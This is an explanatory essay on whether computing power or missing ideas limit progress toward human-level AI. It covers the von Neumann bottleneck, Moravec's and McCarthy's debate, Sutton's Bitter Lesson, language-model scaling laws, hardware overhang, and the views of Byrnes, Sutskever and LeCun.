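# Hardware or software: what limits progress to human-level AI, and the von Neumann bottleneck

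## What hardware, software and the von Neumann architecture are

Hardware is the physical machinery of a computer, including its chips, memory and the wires between them. Software is the set of instructions that the machinery carries out. Human-level AI means AI that can do the range of intellectual tasks a person can. Writers differ on whether it must also match a person's cost, learning speed or energy use. For example, a machine that equaled a good physicist but used as much power as a small town would qualify only if energy use didn't count. Since the 1970s, researchers have disagreed about whether hardware or software is holding back human-level AI, and a minority thinks the problem is the separation between the two, which dates mostly from the twenty years after 1936.

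### The stored-program computer

Between 1943 and 1945 a team at the University of Pennsylvania built ENIAC, the first programmable electronic computer. Operators programmed it by setting switches and running cables between its units, and setting up and debugging one program could take three weeks. The machine contained almost 18,000 vacuum tubes, and 11,000 of them were used for a working memory that held only 200 decimal digits. J. Presper Eckert, who designed ENIAC with John Mauchly, estimated that its cables and switches in effect held about 7,000 more digits of program and data.

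The mathematician John von Neumann joined the team as it planned a successor, EDVAC. His "First Draft of a Report on the EDVAC", which circulated in 1945, divided the new machine into what he called organs. An arithmetic unit calculates, and a control unit works through the instructions in order. A memory holds both the data and the instructions, all coded as numbers. Input and output organs move information between the memory and an outside medium such as punched cards. Von Neumann was tentative about keeping instructions and data in one memory, writing only that it was "tempting to treat the entire memory as one organ". He expected programs to be short compared with the data they worked on, so one mechanism for both would simplify the machine. People still dispute how much of the design was his and how much was Eckert's and Mauchly's.

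In a column for Communications of the ACM, the historians Thomas Haigh and Mark Priestley define the von Neumann architecture by the way it runs. The machine retrieves instructions from memory, decodes them and executes them, using a single connection to main memory and a single arithmetic unit. A small case shows what this involves. Suppose memory cells 100 and 101 hold the numbers 7 and 5, and the program has to put their sum in cell 102. A simple machine of this type needs three instructions, which occupy memory cells of their own:

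1. Copy cell 100 into the arithmetic unit. The control unit fetches this instruction, then fetches the 7.
2. Add cell 101. The control unit fetches this instruction, then fetches the 5, and the arithmetic unit adds.
3. Copy the result to cell 102. The control unit fetches this instruction, then writes 12 into the cell.

One addition has taken six trips along the connection to memory, three for instructions and three for data, and only one trip can happen at a time. If engineers speed up only the arithmetic unit, it spends most of its time waiting. The programming-language designer John Backus named this the von Neumann bottleneck in the 1970s. The University of Vermont's teaching material *Stored program paradigm* explains that the bottleneck grew worse as processors became faster, and memory access became the limit on overall performance.

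Von Neumann wanted as few components as possible and proposed to achieve this by "never performing two operations simultaneously", though he admitted that everyone else was thinking in the opposite direction. Fewer components mattered because vacuum tubes were bulky, unreliable and a fire risk. EDSAC, which a Cambridge team built on the EDVAC pattern and first ran in 1949, used about 3,000 tubes to ENIAC's 18,000. That saving justified making operations wait for memory. The wait is much less clearly justified on a chip with billions of transistors, many of them idle while data arrives.

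The phrase "von Neumann machine" covers several features of a 1945 design, some of which have lasted longer than others. In *Reconsidering the Stored-Program Concept*, Haigh, Priestley and Rope note that the word "program" never appears in the First Draft, and they trace the phrase "stored program" to a small IBM team in 1949. They prefer to split the design into a style of code, an architecture and a choice of components. The components (mercury delay lines and vacuum tubes) were replaced first. The architecture lasted longer, though parallel processing and other changes gradually weakened its rule of one operation at a time. The style of code, numbered instructions that the machine runs in sequence unless an instruction makes it jump to another, survives largely intact. So critics who blame today's AI hardware for being "von Neumann" have a case if they mean that memory and processor are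 separate, but the complaint is decades out of date if they mean that the hardware does one thing at a time.

Textbooks usually contrast this design with the Harvard architecture, which has separate memories and paths for instructions and data. The processor can then fetch its next instruction while it reads or writes data, which reduces the six steps of the example to four. The name refers to the Harvard Mark I, a wartime machine that read its instructions from punched tape and kept its numbers in electromechanical counters. According to *The Myth of the Harvard Architecture* (Pawson, 2022), engineers coined the term decades later, when they were designing microcontrollers. Pawson also complains, in Computing at School's *75 years old today the modern computer*, that vendors and textbooks present the Harvard design as having replaced von Neumann's. Most processors today combine the two designs.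 Small, fast memories beside the processor keep instructions and data apart, while the main memory holds both.

The Harvard design's separate path for instructions does little to help AI. What a neural network has learned is a very large amount of data, and that data moves along the data path in either design.

### How software came apart from hardware

ENIAC's original programs consisted of cables and switch settings, so nobody could have copied them onto another kind of machine. But the idea that one fixed machine could do any calculation, given the right description, is older than ENIAC. In *On Computable Numbers* (1936), the mathematician Alan Turing imagined a device that moves along a paper tape, reading and writing one symbol at a time according to a finite table of rules. Each rule has five parts: the device's current state, the symbol on the current square, the symbol to write there,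 a move (left, right or none), and the next state.

Turing then showed how to write out any such table as a string of letters and put the string on the tape of another machine, the universal machine. The universal machine keeps a record of what the imitated device would be doing. At each step it takes the latest entry, searches the string for the rule that matches, carries out that rule, and adds a new entry. Replacing the string makes the same machine do a different job. Turing's biographer Andrew Hodges explains in The Alan Turing Internet Scrapbook's *Computable Numbers and the Turing Machine, 1936* that, beyond a certain modest complexity, a more laborious task needs only more storage, not a more complicated machine.

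It would be easy to conclude that hardware does not matter. Von Neumann saw the catch early. In lecture notes that Priestley found in an archive, and that he and Haigh date to the second half of 1945, von Neumann describes Turing's paper-tape device and remarks that the analogy with a real high-speed computer breaks down, because "one cannot wait for the machine to go all eternity". Only after that does he go on to the universal machine. Turing's result settles what a machine can compute in the end. It leaves open how long the calculation takes and what it costs, and the argument about hardware and AI is almost entirely about time and cost. (Haigh and Priestley think von Neumann took no important feature of EDVAC from Turing. The philosopher Jack Copeland thinks he regarded the fundamental idea as Turing's.)

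Storing programs in memory was not enough to make them portable. The first builders who followed the First Draft each devised their own codes, and only two of the many resulting machines, ILLIAC and ORDVAC, had compatible instruction sets. An instruction set is the list of operations a processor can carry out, with the code for each and its exact effect. When several designers adopt the same list, programmers can use any instruction on it, and chip designers can arrange the circuits however they like, provided that every instruction has the agreed effect. A laptop chip from Intel and one from AMD differ in layout, speed and power consumption, but both can run the same program file and produce the same answer. Kleiner, in *Consciousness qua Mortal Computation*, calls the instruction set the boundary between software and hardware. Compilers, which translate programming languages into machine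 instructions, also let programmers use the same source text for several instruction sets.

What an AI system learns can also be moved from one machine to another. Kleiner quotes Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, as saying that the knowledge in a program or a trained network "does not die when the hardware dies", because another physical copy of the hardware can run it. A company can therefore train a system once and run it on thousands of chips.

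### Neural networks, weights and compute

Von Neumann's First Draft cites only a 1943 paper in which Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts described networks of idealised neurons. Von Neumann drew EDVAC's circuits in a notation based on theirs, so neurons appear throughout the founding document of the architecture that critics now call unlike the brain. Those neurons were a way of writing down logic, though, and AI researchers later took up neural networks largely to get away from logic.

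In this report, a neural network is a program that turns input numbers into output numbers using many simple units. Each unit multiplies its inputs by adjustable numbers, called weights or parameters, and adds up the products. It then passes on the sum, usually after a small further step such as replacing a negative sum with zero. For example, a unit with inputs 4 and 1 and weights 0.5 and 2 outputs 0.5 × 4 + 2 × 1 = 4.

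Training means adjusting the weights until the outputs are correct on a set of examples. Suppose the right answer in this case was 5. The output was too low, so the training program raises both weights slightly, with a bigger increase for the one with the larger input. The new weights might be 0.7 and 2.05, which give an output of 0.7 × 4 + 2.05 × 1 = 4.85, closer to 5. Training a large network takes an enormous number of such corrections across all its weights and examples. Running the trained network, which engineers call inference, doesn't change the weights, but the hardware must still read them from memory.

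Compute is the amount of calculation available or used, usually measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). One FLOP is a single arithmetic operation, such as an addition or multiplication, on two numbers that may have fractional parts. The unit above used three FLOP, two multiplications and one addition. In a large network of the simplest kind, nearly every weight requires one multiplication and one addition, so a network with a billion weights needs about two billion FLOP to process one input. FLOP per second is a rate, which is easy to confuse with the total. A chip that performs 10¹⁵ FLOP per second performs about 8.6 × 10¹⁹ FLOP in a day of 86,400 seconds.

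### What it means for one input to hold back progress

A binding constraint is the input whose increase would speed progress while increases in the others would do little. Imagine a bakery that wants to sell as many kinds of bread as it can, and whose ovens each bake one kind a day. With two ovens and ten recipes it sells two kinds. An eleventh recipe changes nothing, and a third oven adds a third kind, so ovens are the binding constraint. Once the bakery has ten ovens, things are the other way round, and the next oven stands cold until somebody writes another recipe. The number of kinds on sale is the smaller of two numbers:

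kinds of bread = min(ovens, recipes)

AI may not be like this. If the bakery only wants to sell loaves, and a good recipe is one that bakes quickly, then a recipe that halves the baking time raises output as much as doubling the ovens. Output is the number of ovens multiplied by loaves per oven, so improving either always helps and neither is the single bottleneck. Much of the disagreement over hardware and software is about which bakery AI research resembles. If a better algorithm is mainly a way to get the same result from less compute, then ideas and chips can substitute for each other, and the question is which costs less. If human-level AI depends on an idea that nobody has had, more chips cannot replace it. Hardware could also be the limit, if a good idea proves useful only on machines that do not yet exist.

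Whether hardware or software limits progress can also depend on the activity. Training a system of known design takes a great deal of compute in one long effort. Running it takes much less compute per answer, but each user adds to the total, and memory speed can matter more than arithmetic speed. Discovering how to build the system takes ideas, and also compute for the experiments that test them. A laboratory that found the right method might well then be limited by a shortage of chips.

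The limiting factor also changes with time. In 1945 the design of the stored-program computer existed on paper, but builders lacked a memory large enough to hold the programs and data. Haigh and colleagues describe memory as the dominant challenge of the late 1940s, when a team's success depended largely on whether it could get cathode-ray tubes or delay lines to store data reliably. EDSAC ran its first programs four years after the First Draft. By 1956 it would have been much easier than in 1946 to argue that computing was short of ideas, because programming methods were a more plausible example of what was missing.

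Three views about what holds back human-level AI have had serious defenders. The first is that the limit is computing power, because general methods keep improving as they get more of it. The second is that researchers do not understand intelligence well enough, and faster machines will not give them that understanding. The third is that hardware and software should not be separate at all, and that AI needs machines that, like brains, calculate in the same material that stores what they have learned.

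## The view that computing power is what matters

In *The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE* (May 1976), Hans Moravec, a graduate student at Stanford's AI laboratory, accused the field of ignoring its main problem, a shortage of computing power. He estimated that the human brain had about a million times the power of a PDP-10, a typical computer at the big AI centers. In the closing section, which he titled "Bombast", he wrote, "The enormous shortage of ability to compute is distorting our work."

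Moravec argued by analogy with flight. Birds, bats and insects had shown that flight was possible, but people who tried it with engines too weak for their weight, as Samuel Langley did with steam, found it "heartbreakingly difficult". With a strong engine even a crude wing flies, and engineers can then improve the wing by watching how it performs. Moravec thought AI researchers were trying to design the perfect wing from theory. They knew brute-force methods, which try enormous numbers of possibilities, but their machines ran these too slowly to be useful, so they spent years looking for methods that needed less computation and might not exist. With more computing power they could test rival methods against each other and learn from the results. He attributed some of the resistance to this view to snobbery, because leading figures wanted AI to be like theoretical physics, where they would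 find the laws of intelligence first and build the machines afterward.

A reply came within weeks, probably from the laboratory's director, John McCarthy, whose initials are on the file. *Comments on "The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE" by Hans Moravec* (1976) doubted that the ideas of the day would produce human-level intelligence even with a billion times the power, and called the claim about known brute-force solutions "simply false". It supported this with a short calculation. By Moravec's figures, human vision applies about a thousand simple operations to each image, and a PDP-10 took 160 seconds to apply one of them to a picture of a million points. Processing one picture would therefore take 160,000 seconds, a little under two days, or about nine hours on the newer KL-10, so anyone who had a brute-force method for vision could demonstrate it by running it overnight.

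This is a good challenge to anyone who claims to have a finished method, but it works less well against methods that have to learn. At nine hours a picture, training on 100,000 pictures would take about a century, and the researcher would then want to change the program and train it again. The vision programs that eventually worked learned from large sets of examples. The writer also granted that the shortest path to AI "may well include" Moravec's million-fold increase.

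### Thirty years at one MIPS

Moravec expected a million dollars to buy the equivalent of a million PDP-10s by 1986. By his own later figures, he was wrong by a factor of about a thousand. A PDP-10 ran at just under 1 MIPS (a million instructions per second), and in 1990 a cheap personal computer with that much power still cost $1,000, so a million dollars bought the equivalent of about a thousand PDP-10s. The error is stronger evidence against Moravec's forecasting than against his argument, which nobody could test until enough computing power was available.

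Moravec returned to the subject in 1998. *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* traces the computing power available to AI researchers. Between 1960 and 1990 computers became about a hundred thousand times more powerful, but the power available to a single AI program stayed at about 1 MIPS. In the 1950s the few AI centers had the largest computers. Later, budgets shrank, the number of research groups grew, and researchers moved to cheaper machines. By the mid-1980s many had their own $10,000 workstation, which ran no faster than the old shared computer. After 1990 the power per program doubled every year, reaching 500 MIPS by 1998, and machines began to read print, recognize speech and steer vehicles across country. Moravec attributed thirty of AI's fifty years of apparent failure to the earlier stagnation in computing power.

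New ideas arrived in the same years as the new machines, so we can't tell from the history alone which caused the progress. Moravec argued that more computing power made the new ideas usable. When computers reached 10 MIPS, programs for reading print relied on hand-built detectors for the parts of letters. Programs that could learn unfamiliar typefaces from examples appeared once computers passed 100 MIPS.

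Moravec's best evidence is chess, which escaped the freeze. Computer companies wanted the publicity and lent chess programmers their biggest machines from 1960 onward, and chess programs improved steadily while the rest of AI stalled. In 1997 IBM's Deep Blue, which examined 200 million positions a second, beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov. Moravec attributes the progress to a handful of good ideas and a ten-million-fold increase in the number of move sequences a machine could explore. But chess programmers knew early on that they could turn more power into better play by searching further ahead. In 1976 nobody could name an equivalent method for understanding a sentence, and this was the main disagreement between Moravec and his critic.

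The inventor Ray Kurzweil held a more moderate version of the view. In Edge's *ONE HALF AN ARGUMENT* he called sufficient hardware a "necessary but not sufficient condition" for human-level intelligence. He estimated that the productivity of software developers doubled about every six years, while the computing that a dollar buys doubled about every year. At those rates, software productivity would grow by a factor of 4 over twelve years, and computing per dollar by a factor of about 4,000. He expected researchers to get the missing software from the brain, and to have detailed models of its several hundred regions within thirty years. Today's language models owe very little to brain scans, but they are an example of the "self-organizing methods such as neural nets" that he mentioned as a way to get complex behavior without programming it piece by piece.

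### The Bitter Lesson

Richard Sutton's *The Bitter Lesson* (2019) is the best-known modern statement of this view. Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning (training by reward), wrote that "general methods that leverage computation" eventually work far better than any others. He meant search, which tries out possibilities, and learning, which adjusts a program from data or experience.

His explanation is that researchers plan over short periods. A researcher on a three-year project treats the available computing power as fixed, and the quickest way to improve a program is then to build in what people know about the problem. If the computing power that a dollar buys doubles every two years, the researcher loses little by doing this, because power grows by a factor of only about 2.8 during the project. Over twenty years it grows by a factor of about a thousand. Simpler programs that search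 or learn can use that extra power, which programs full of human knowledge often can't.

Sutton gives four cases:

- In chess, most researchers had tried to program human understanding of the game, and were dismayed when deep search on special hardware beat Kasparov.
- In Go the same thing happened twenty years later. The winning programs also played against themselves to learn which positions were promising.
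- In speech recognition, the US defense research agency DARPA ran a competition in the 1970s. Programs with built-in knowledge of words, speech sounds and the vocal tract lost to statistical ones that did far more computation, and neural networks later took this further.
- In vision, researchers wrote programs to find edges, cylinders and other features that they had chosen themselves. Neural networks that learn their own features have replaced those programs.

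Software still matters on this view. Sutton is giving advice about which software to write as hardware gets cheaper, and people had to invent self-play and the statistical methods. He claims that the benefits of such methods grow in proportion to the computing power behind them, while built-in knowledge brings quick gains that then level off.

The roboticist Rodney Brooks replied within about a week, in *A Better Lesson*, that AI still relied on human ingenuity, only in different places. The networks that label images use convolution, which applies the same small detector at every position in a picture. People build this in because objects can appear anywhere, and a network that had to learn that itself would need vastly more computation. People also choose the network's structure, plan its training and label its examples. Brooks mentions a network that mistook a stop sign with tape on it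 for a speed-limit sign, a mistake no human driver makes, because stop signs are red. If engineers fix this by collecting millions more labeled pictures, they are still supplying the knowledge, but at greater expense. He wanted researchers to count the total cost of a solution, including electricity. A self-driving car's computers used about 2,500 watts, compared with 20 for a human brain.

Brooks is right that people still do the inventing, which is easy to forget when reading Sutton's essay. But Brooks's best example is weaker now. Engineers often process images with transformers, the type of network behind language models, which learn from data most of what convolution builds in. In 2021, a Stanford study panel wrote in AI100's *Does it appear “building in how we think” works* that the answer was somewhere between the two views. The panel also suggested that the dominance of deep learning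 (the training of many-layered neural networks) "may be coming to an end", partly because the computing used in the largest training runs could not keep growing so fast. Developers have kept increasing that computing, and deep learning is still dominant five years later.

### What ten times the compute buys

Sutton's evidence is a set of historical cases that he chose. Scaling laws quantify the claim, at least for language models. A language model learns by predicting the next token in a text, and its loss measures how badly it predicts. The loss is the average, over many tokens, of the natural logarithm of 1/p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. A model that gives every correct token a probability of 5% has a loss of about 3.0.

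Researchers led by a group at OpenAI trained models of many sizes and found that loss falls along a smooth curve. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, give this formula for a model of the best size for its budget:

L = (C₀ / C)^0.050

L is the loss, C is the compute used in training, and C₀ is a constant that depends on the text and how it is divided into tokens. Ten times the compute multiplies the loss by 10^(−0.050), or 0.89. A loss of 3.0 becomes 2.67, and the typical probability of the correct token rises from 5% to 6.9%. The relationship held across eight orders of magnitude of compute. The shape of the network made very little difference. When Kaplan and colleagues kept the number of weights constant and varied the ratio of width to depth by a factor of 40, the loss changed by only a few percent. Moravec's critic had asked for a method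 that turns raw power into ability, and training these networks was such a method for predicting text.

The formula can't hold forever, because nobody can predict text perfectly. A sentence that begins "My sister's name is" could continue in thousands of ways. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, therefore added a floor:

L = E + A / N^α + B / D^β

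E is the lowest loss any model can reach. N is the number of weights, D is the number of training tokens, and the two fractions are the loss added by having too few of each. Training takes about six FLOP per weight per token, so with a fixed amount of compute, a bigger model means less training text. For ten times the compute, Kaplan and colleagues had recommended a model 5.5 times larger and only 1.8 times the text. After training more than 400 models, Hoffmann and colleagues concluded that both should grow by a factor of about 3.2. They tested this with a model called Chinchilla, which had a quarter of the weights of an earlier model, Gopher, and more than four times the training text. Chinchilla clearly outperformed Gopher with the same compute, which showed that dividing compute well between model size and text could improve results a great deal.

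Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) later found in *Chinchilla Scaling* that the published constants fitted the data poorly because the fitting program had stopped too early. They recovered 240 data points from a graph in the original paper and got a floor of 1.82, with α = 0.348 and β = 0.366. When the compute budget is divided in the best way, these two exponents combine into a single exponent for compute, αβ / (α + β) = 0.178. Ten times the compute then multiplies the part of the loss above the floor by 0.66, so a model with a loss of 2.12 would improve to 2.02.

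How much a model's abilities improve as its loss falls is a separate question. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that the scaling pattern has held across six orders of magnitude of model size, but that it is only an observed regularity and may break down at larger scales. OpenAI discontinued GPT-4.5 even though it had improved about as much as scaling laws predict. However, *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) found that compute could predict some abilities. It used some 7,000 versions of models from 2022 to 2026 to estimate the best test score developers could reach with a given amount of compute in pre-training, the initial training on text. Estimates from older models predicted the best scores of newer ones well on four of six tests. In mathematical reasoning, the best score reachable with a given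 amount of compute kept rising, so something besides pre-training compute was improving.

### The Scaling Paradox

The philosopher Toby Ord thinks people have misread these curves. In Forethought's *The Scaling Paradox* (2025), he points out that they look impressive because both axes are logarithmic. With an exponent of 0.050, halving the loss means doubling the compute twenty times, a millionfold increase. GPT-3 used about 70 times the compute of GPT-2, and GPT-4 about 70 times that of GPT-3. In any other field, he says, people would expect a visible improvement from 70 times the resources, and would take the need for such increases as a sign that the approach was failing. Better algorithms reduce the compute needed, but in his view they don't change the slope of the curve.

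The figure of a million depends on measuring the loss from zero. If some of the loss is unavoidable, as Hoffmann and colleagues assume, a fairer measure is how much more compute it takes to halve the avoidable part. With the corrected constants, it takes about 50 times as much. That is still a lot, and nobody knows how much ability comes with each halving, but it makes scaling look less hopeless. In *Scaling ‘Diminishing Returns’*, the essayist Gwern Branwen argues that returns to scale have always diminished in the ordinary sense, so the phrase "diminishing returns" is informative only when results are worse than the known curves predict.

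Ord himself offers another reply, that scaling can be profitable even when it yields only small improvements in a model's loss. A system that could do half of all human work would be worth far more than its training cost, and a small technical improvement may be enough to make a product useful. He accepts that progress per year has been impressive even though progress per dollar has not. In February 2026, in *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread*, he predicted that the boost AI gets from scaling would roughly halve, with a noticeable slowdown from 2027 onward.

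The LessWrong post *thoughts on toby ords ai scaling series* objects that somebody could have said the same in 2023, when returns from pre-training were weakening. Developers then found two more ways to use compute, by training models with rewards on problems with checkable answers and by letting models work longer on each question. The post estimates that algorithms improve about threefold a year and hardware about 1.4-fold. Together, these would multiply effective compute by ten every 1.6 years, even if nobody finds a third use and spending does not rise relative to the economy. This is a reasonable answer to Ord, but it is awkward for Moravec's side because most of the growth comes from algorithms. At 1.4-fold a year, hardware alone would take nearly seven years to produce the same tenfold increase.

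Lu (2026), in *Continued AI Scaling Requires Repeated Efficiency Doublings*, calculates how much training would reduce a model's loss if the energy supply stayed constant. With a compute exponent of 0.063 and no gains in efficiency, ten years of training would cut the loss above the floor by about 14%. If the computation done per unit of energy doubled every two years, the cut would be about 25%. Lu lists several sources of these doublings, including better chips, less precise arithmetic, networks that use only some of their weights at a time, and better scheduling. Programmers therefore produce a good part of what looks like growth in computing power.

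### What the spending shows

AI companies have put a great deal of money behind this view, which they seem unlikely to have done if computing power made little difference. Developers and investors use scaling laws to guide major investment decisions, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, and today's leading systems cost hundreds of millions of dollars to train. Ord describes the leading laboratories as quadrupling their infrastructure every year. He thinks this could continue until developers run short of power, chips or training data, as long as each system earns enough to pay for the next.

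Computing power does make a difference, but perhaps mainly to sales. Every answer that a customer pays for uses computing, so a company with more customers needs more chips whether or not its researchers have run short of them. Similarly, an airline's fuel bill is very weak evidence of what limits aircraft design. Spending is also a poor guide to scarcity when money can buy chips but not ideas. A company that lacked ideas might hire a few more researchers, but it would probably still spend most of its budget on chips, because it can order them by the thousand.

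OpenAI has argued that more compute produces better models, which attract customers, whose payments buy more compute. It published graphs in which its compute and revenue both tripled each year. Ord doubts that the growth in compute caused the growth in revenue. Loss responds to compute with an exponent of about 0.05, and it would be a strange coincidence if revenue, which also depends on competitors, prices and the supply of new customers, responded with an exponent of almost exactly 1. He thinks it is more likely that growing revenue let the company buy more compute.

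Still, serving customers and running experiments compete for many of the same chips, so when customers use more, a company has fewer left for research. It can also move chips back to research if it finds an experiment worth running. Ord takes the inefficiency of current methods as a hint that much better ones exist, since people become intelligent without reading the whole internet. If somebody finds a better method, companies can run it in the data centers they built for today's models.

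## The view that the missing ingredient is understanding

John McCarthy, who named the field of artificial intelligence, told lay readers in *What Is Artificial Intelligence?* (2007) that the computers of thirty years earlier "were fast enough if only we knew how to program them". In 1977 that meant machines like the PDP-10, so McCarthy was contradicting Moravec. He also reported that most AI researchers thought new fundamental ideas were necessary, and said this was why nobody could predict when human-level AI would arrive.

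Moravec took Deep Blue as evidence that computing power brings ability. McCarthy concluded from the same chess programs that when a program needs a huge amount of computation to match a person, its designers don't understand how the person manages with less. His best example was the board game Go. A human player divides a position into several local fights, works out each one, and then considers how they affect each other. If there are three fights with 1,000 possible lines of play in each, someone who studies them separately has 3,000 lines to examine, while a program that treats every combination as a new case has a billion. Chess programs also analyze the whole board, but their speed makes up for it. Speed was not enough in Go, and the programs played badly in 2007.

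McCarthy was right that Go needed a new idea, but the programs that beat the champions succeeded instead by learning from enormous numbers of games how to judge positions. If they divide the board into local fights at all, they learned to do so without being programmed to.

He also thought the answer might be simple and still take a very long time to find. In an interview titled *AI will be simple*, he said the hardest part of a future AI textbook to write would be explaining why nobody had thought of it 200 years earlier. Leibniz invented binary numbers but missed propositional logic, the rules for combining statements with "and", "or" and "not". George Boole worked it out about 150 years later, using no equipment that Leibniz lacked.

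### Hardware overhang

If McCarthy was right, hardware keeps improving while everyone waits for the idea, and when the idea comes there is far more hardware than it needs. This surplus is called a hardware overhang. Shulman and Sandberg (2010), in *Implications of a software-limited singularity*, start from an argument that Moravec and others had made: cheap computers will soon exceed the brain's processing power, the software will follow within about two decades, and so human-level AI will probably exist before 2060. (A singularity, in this literature, is a runaway growth of machine intelligence.)

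Better hardware doesn't necessarily lead to the software that human-level AI needs. *Why early singularities are softer* (Sandberg, 2010) summarizes the case that computers had become a billion times more powerful since 1970 and the number of people in computer science had grown twentyfold, but AI had not improved as radically. The suggested explanation is that the necessary inventions have to come one after another. Researchers must wait for the result of one experiment before they can design the next, so 10,000 people working for one year probably can't do what 1,000 people do in ten.

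Suppose computing power per dollar doubles every two years, and in 2030 a large company can just afford to run one human-level AI. If the software is ready in 2030, the company runs one copy that year, two in 2032 and four in 2034. If the software isn't ready until 2050, the same money pays for about a thousand copies on the first day. Salamon (2011) adds that the company could use the surplus computing power for speed instead, since software, unlike a brain, can move to faster hardware. Sandberg concludes that people who expect the software to be difficult should expect human-level AI to arrive late and in a sharp jump, and that it is hard to argue coherently for a late but smooth arrival.

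The argument depends on the first version being reasonably efficient. First versions of programs often aren't, and an inefficient one might need every chip its makers could buy, leaving no surplus until somebody improved it.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021), objects to treating the hardware requirement as a fixed number. Moravec had estimated that the brain performs about 10¹³ operations per second, and predicted that supercomputers would reach this speed, and with it human-level AI, around 2010. Supercomputers reached it in 2008 without producing human-level AI. Yudkowsky argues that the date depends on three things: how much computing power is available, how fast knowledge about intelligence grows, and how much computing power human-level AI requires at each level of knowledge. Moravec had a good graph of the first but nothing for the other two. Human-level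 AI becomes possible when the available computing power meets the requirement, which falls as people learn more, but nobody knows what the requirement is at any given time.

Yudkowsky compares Moravec's method to a forecast based on energy. A brain uses about 20 watts, but nobody would conclude that human-level AI becomes possible once engineers can supply a computer with 20 watts. He is also confident that an artificial mind could match a human one with fewer operations than the brain uses. A typical neuron fires at most about 200 times a second, so anything a person does in half a second takes at most about a hundred sequential steps. The brain compensates by doing a vast number of things at once. A chip can do billions of steps in sequence each second, which sometimes lets it do a task with far fewer operations. To find a name in an alphabetical list of a million, a computer can check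 the middle entry, discard half the list and repeat, which takes about 20 comparisons. A machine that had to finish in one step would need to make a million comparisons at once. This is a good reason to think that human-level AI could need fewer operations than the brain uses, but it doesn't show how to build such a system.

### An undiscovered brain-like algorithm

Steven Byrnes, in *Foom & Doom 1* (2025), holds the most extreme current form of the view. He believes there is an undiscovered "simple(ish) core of intelligence" that language models lack and will never have, however much developers scale them. His evidence is the human cortex, the brain's outer layer, which consists of about 100 million similar units. Byrnes regards it as more or less a single learning algorithm that starts out knowing nothing. The plan for the whole brain has to fit in the genome, which is small, and not much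 evolution separates people from chimpanzees. Yet this one design enabled people to invent farming, science and rockets, which have no obvious connection to survival on the savannah.

Byrnes guesses that the algorithm would need about one gaming GPU (graphics processing unit, the type of chip developers usually use to train neural networks), even for training from scratch. That is a thousandth of the compute that developers were using to train language models in 2022, so if he is right, the overhang is already enormous. Once such a system does anything impressive, he expects it to need between 0 and 30 person-years of further work to go far beyond human ability, and to take two years at the very most.

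The obvious objection is that somebody would have found such a valuable algorithm by now. Byrnes admits that such sudden breakthroughs are rare, but points out that people took a long time to put wheels on suitcases, and that the Riemann hypothesis was still unsolved despite a million-dollar prize. A commenter on *Foom & Doom 1* unintentionally supports him. A training run of 3 × 10²³ FLOP, very roughly the computation a human brain does in a lifetime, cost about $200,000 in 2025, and the commenter expected this to fall to about $30,000 within five years. Until recently, then, few people could have tested a brain-like algorithm at full size, so past failures are weaker evidence than they seem. But this also means that finding the missing idea may have depended on better hardware, which is closer to Moravec's position than to McCarthy's.

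Other commenters doubt that the idea is missing. One points out that several alternatives to the transformer now match it but don't clearly beat it, and infers that most gains come from scale. Another replies that the alternatives may all share a flaw in the overall approach. A third, who has modeled parts of the brain beneath the cortex, thinks the cortex does roughly what a transformer does, and that the missing parts are elsewhere in the brain. In that case, developers could add those parts to a language model instead of starting again.

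Byrnes's argument from the genome shows that a short recipe for general intelligence exists, but not that today's recipe is wrong. The program that defines and trains a transformer is also short, and nearly all of a language model's complexity comes from what it learns.

### A return to research

Ilya Sutskever has a more moderate view. He co-created AlexNet, the image-recognition network that set off the deep learning boom in 2012, and later co-founded OpenAI. In a November 2025 interview with Dwarkesh Patel, *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*, he said that AI had an age of research from about 2012 to 2020 and an age of scaling from 2020 to 2025. He said companies liked scaling because it was a low-risk way to invest. He doubted that another hundredfold increase in scale would transform everything, and expected a return to research, "just with big computers".

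Sutskever thinks the bottleneck has moved from computing power to ideas. In the 1990s, people had good ideas, but their computers were too small to demonstrate them convincingly. Now, he says, there are more companies than ideas. AlexNet was trained on two GPUs, and no experiment in the original transformer paper used more than 64, which he equates to about two of today's GPUs.

Sutskever finds today's models most lacking in generalization, the ability to apply what one has learned to new cases. He asks Patel to imagine two students. One practices competitive programming for 10,000 hours and memorizes every technique. The other practices for 100 hours and also does well. Most people would expect the second to have the better career, and Sutskever thinks today's models are like the first student, only more so.

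Sutskever infers that people have a better general method of learning, because they learn mathematics and programming from few examples, and evolution can't have prepared anyone for programming. He accepts that evolution prepared people to learn vision and movement quickly, since our ancestors needed both for millions of years. This argument is stronger than Byrnes's because it gives a reason to think the advantage lies in how people learn rather than in what they know at birth. Sutskever adds that neurons may do more computing than researchers think, which would partly support the hardware view.

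He says he has ideas about the missing principle but can't discuss them because of competition, so nobody outside his company can judge them. The company, Safe Superintelligence, has raised $3 billion but can't outspend its rivals on chips, so the view that progress depends on ideas suits its position. He had earlier made a similar remark to Reuters, adding that "Scaling the right thing matters more now than ever". *Is AI progress slowing down?* said at the time that it was premature to declare model scaling dead, and warned against trusting the forecasts of industry leaders who kept changing their minds.

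### World models and learning from experience

Yann LeCun, another pioneer of neural networks, thinks the missing piece is a world model, a component that predicts how a situation will change if the system takes a given action. A person carrying a full cup can imagine it spilling and slow down, without first having to spill many cups. Text is a poor source for this knowledge because writers leave out what every reader already knows. LeCun's *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (2022) proposed training networks on video and other sensory data to predict a summary of what comes next rather than every detail. A network can predict that a tree will still be there, but not how each leaf will move in the wind. The system would then plan by trying out actions in its model and choosing the one with the best predicted result.

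LeCun likes to point out that teenagers learn to drive with about ten hours of practice. Sutskever brought this up with Patel and agreed about the ten hours, but he thought it proved less than it seemed to because a learner driver already has excellent vision. He recalled being able to recognize cars well enough for driving when he was five.

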